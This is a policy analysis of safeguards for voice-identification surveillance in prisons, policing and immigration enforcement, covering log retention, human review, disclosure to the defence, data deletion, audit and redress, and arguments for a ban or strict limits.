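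Six months is a short minimum period for keeping logs in criminal cases. Medhanie Berhe spent three years in custody before an Italian court accepted that he was not the smuggler on the intercepted calls. In a case like his, logs kept for only six months might have been deleted before the defence could examine them.

Logs also need to include comparisons that did not lead to an alert. If a man's angry calls keep scoring just below the threshold, they won't appear in a list of alerts. An auditor can find the pattern with access to all the scores and to recordings whose speakers are known. But a log of every comparison is also a detailed record of whom people phone, so it needs its own tight access controls.

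### Human review

Under the AI Act, two trained people must separately confirm a remote identification before anyone acts on it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as a condition of live police use. The Omnibus postponed the article containing this rule for high-risk systems generally. The article also allows national law to waive the double check in policing and migration where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. LEO's promise that qualified staff will review each finding is a company commitment, not a legal requirement.

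A second reviewer would remove many false alerts but also reject many correct ones. If each reviewer were right 73% of the time, as listeners were with screams, and their mistakes were unrelated, requiring both to confirm an alert would let through 7% of false alerts and reject 47% of correct ones. In practice, the two would often make the same mistakes because they would be listening to the same shouting.

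In 2019, according to The Next Web, a reporter at the Fort Bend County jail watched a sergeant review calls flagged by Investigator Pro, an older product from the prison phone company Securus. The system's ratings for its matches ranged from 45 to 83 percent. The sergeant acknowledged that a defence lawyer might contest such matches, but still passed the calls on to prosecutors. If the ratings were true probabilities, a 45 percent match would mean the speaker was more likely to be someone else. One sergeant's decisions can't show how reviewers behave in general, but they illustrate how little a review may filter out.

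### Decisions based on an alert

A rule against acting on an alert alone can limit harm even where review is weak. The AI Act will forbid police from making any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a retrospective identification. Directive 2016/680 already restricts such decisions when they are fully automated, though national laws can permit them with safeguards.

If a rule bars only decisions based "solely" on a voice-match score, a reviewer who glances at the score and clicks "confirm" has arguably satisfied it. The European Commission suggests checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time, which is a better safeguard. If a prison suspects a caller of using another prisoner's PIN, it could check footage from the camera above the phone. This would clear a prisoner whose voice failed to match because he was crying, as long as the prison looked at the footage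 before punishing him. It would not help when a system searching for a suspect fails to recognize his voice.

The rule may not cover smaller consequences either. Closer monitoring of a prisoner's calls, or a note on his file, might have no "legal effect" but could still influence how staff treat him for years.

### Notice and disclosure to the defence

People can't contest a voice match unless they know about it. Under Directive 2016/680, authorities must provide certain information to the people whose data they hold, but national laws can let them delay or withhold it to protect an investigation. In the United States, prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, but several defence lawyers told reporters in 2019 that nobody had informed them that voiceprints of their clients existed.

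Using alerts as leads makes this harder. If a voice match points police to a house where they find a gun, the prosecution may present only the gun. In the UK, prosecutors generally can't use material from intercepted calls in court, so a match on a tapped phone may shape an investigation without any judge or defence expert examining it.

Disclosure is one of the few safeguards that could expose an error caused by emotional speech after the event, because an expert could compare the speaker's emotional state in the voice profile and the call. To find such an error, the defence needs the recordings, the score, the threshold and the other candidates the system ranked. It should also be told about failed matches, such as a finding that a threatening call did not match the defendant, even though the prosecution may fairly reply that anger lowered the score.

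### Retention and deletion

The longer an agency keeps a voice profile, the more chances it has to use it for another purpose. At Fort Bend, a voiceprint stayed in the system after the person's release unless an expunction order arrived, and the vendor held the data on its own network. LEO's announcement of Verus Voice AI gives no retention period or deletion process. Manríquez reported that ICE hasn't set a retention period for its planned voice profiles.

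ICE's practice with faces suggests that it could keep voice data for a long time. Michigan Public (2025) describes a Department of Homeland Security document on a facial recognition app used by immigration agents. People can't decline to be photographed, and the department keeps the photos for 15 years even when there is no match. Nothing commits ICE to the same period for voices.

Vendors can also use recordings made for security to develop new products. Prison Legal News' *An AI Model From Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* reports that in 2023 Securus began building AI tools from its database of prisoners' recorded calls. Retention rules therefore have to cover the vendor's copies and specify what the vendor may train on them. *U.S. jails expand continuous biometric monitoring as data rules lag* (Kimery, 2026) reports that US correctional rules on consent, retention and reuse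 are inconsistent for other kinds of monitoring, such as wearable sensors and camera analytics.

Clare Garvie, then at Georgetown University, proposed that agencies destroy biometric templates when prosecutors drop charges or a jury acquits. From December 2027, the AI Act will require police to stop a retrospective search and delete the data linked to it if a judge refuses authorisation. The European Commission's draft would still let them keep lawfully obtained original footage and the standard reference database.

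Deleting voice data quickly can make mistakes harder to prove. Someone wrongly flagged from a call made while upset may need the original recording, the old voice profile and the match score to show what went wrong. An agency could remove the profile from the searchable database at once but keep a sealed copy, with the disputed recording, until the case and any complaint are over.

### Audit and redress

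An outside auditor can look for patterns that no single complaint would reveal. From December 2027, EU police will have to record each retrospective identification in the case file and send two regulators annual reports on their use of these systems, leaving out sensitive operational details. The reports may combine several deployments, and a total number of searches won't show whether the system made more errors with frightened callers. An auditor could test this by secretly adding calm and agitated calls from known speakers to the system and comparing the results.

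Sampson (2026), formerly the UK's biometrics commissioner, argues in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* that the more police can do with biometrics, the more they must assure the public about what they are not doing. A prison that promises not to profile relatives can prove it has kept that promise only by opening its whole database to someone independent.

Political oversight is a weak substitute. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, ICE missed an October 2025 deadline for answering senators' questions about its facial recognition app and biometric policies. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) describes a July "shadow hearing" on ICE's technology, an unofficial event that two members of Congress held without the power to compel testimony.

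Redress is better developed in Europe, where people can complain to a data-protection authority, go to court and claim compensation. American prisoners have much less redress. In *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a prison may take away good-conduct time, and so delay a prisoner's release, if "some evidence" supports the disciplinary finding. A voice alert might meet that standard. A fair hearing would at least let the prisoner ask for a new comparison with another call in which he was upset, and see the result.

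### The case for using voice identification

Agencies and vendors argue first that voice checks protect prisoners from each other, as well as protecting investigations. Phone minutes work as money inside prisons, so people trade PINs, borrow them or take them by force. If a stronger man takes a prisoner's PIN, the prisoner may be afraid to report it, and the phone records will then attribute the other man's calls to him.

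Investigators also want to stop prisoners from threatening witnesses or harassing people they have abused, reasons Securus gave in 2019 when it defended its system. LEO presents its products as safety tools and sells them alongside one for suicide prevention. Its chief product officer, Steven Harpe, described earlier tools as "too expensive and too unreliable", which implies that newer ones work properly.

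The argument for using voice identification in surveillance is strongest when someone is in immediate danger. European lawmakers wanted strict limits on live identification but allowed it in searches for kidnapped and trafficked people. If a victim is missing and police have a recording of the trafficker, even a system that is wrong half the time could lead them to the right call sooner than listening to calls at random would.

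### The case for a ban or strict limits

Civil-liberties groups object to the database regardless of its accuracy. People in custody can't freely refuse to join it, and their families never had the choice. The EFF has warned that this kind of technology could be used to profile anyone whose voice crosses into a prison. Senator Ron Wyden has argued that if Securus profits from biometric data seized by the government, "Americans have a right to know".

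According to The Next Web, Bianca Tylek of the Corrections Accountability Project warned in 2019 that companies test voice identification systems on prisoners, whose rights much of the public considers lost. She argued that other groups will be next.

In 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities jointly called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, voices and other human features in publicly accessible spaces. The European Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance in 2023 but later accepted the exceptions, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*. The European Commission acknowledges that remote identification can make people feel watched and discourage them from speaking or assembling freely.

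### Where the two sides disagree

Vendors say that trained reviewers will catch the software's mistakes, but critics doubt it. An agency could settle the question for its own staff by planting false matches, including some that pair recordings of different people speaking angrily, and publishing how many the reviewers catch. No vendor or prison mentioned here has published such a result. Until one does, human review is a weak reason to accept a high error rate.

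It is harder to test whether alerts can remain only leads, and the evidence is discouraging. Recordings with a 45 percent rating went to prosecutors, prison discipline requires very little proof, and a lead can influence a case without appearing in it. A firm rule would prohibit any disciplinary or immigration penalty unless evidence independent of the voice supported it. Agencies might object that some offenders would escape punishment when the voice is the only evidence. A proper forensic comparison is the better answer in those cases, and a recording too emotional for that comparison cannot justify a punishment.

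Better accuracy would address only some of the objections. A system that handled anger and fear well would lead to fewer false accusations against upset prisoners and miss fewer threats, which both sides should welcome. It would also identify more mothers, lawyers and friends, at lower cost, so people who object to the surveillance itself would consider it worse than a poor system. Harpe's complaint about earlier tools suggests that cost and unreliability once limited how far prisons used them.

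Most of the agencies' examples don't require unlimited searching. Witness intimidation usually involves a known case and a short list of phone numbers, so a judge can authorise a narrow search. Detecting stolen PINs requires checking many calls, but only the prisoners' side of them. Neither purpose requires permanent profiles of relatives or a search of every conversation for any uploaded voice, so an agency that wants those powers needs to justify them separately.
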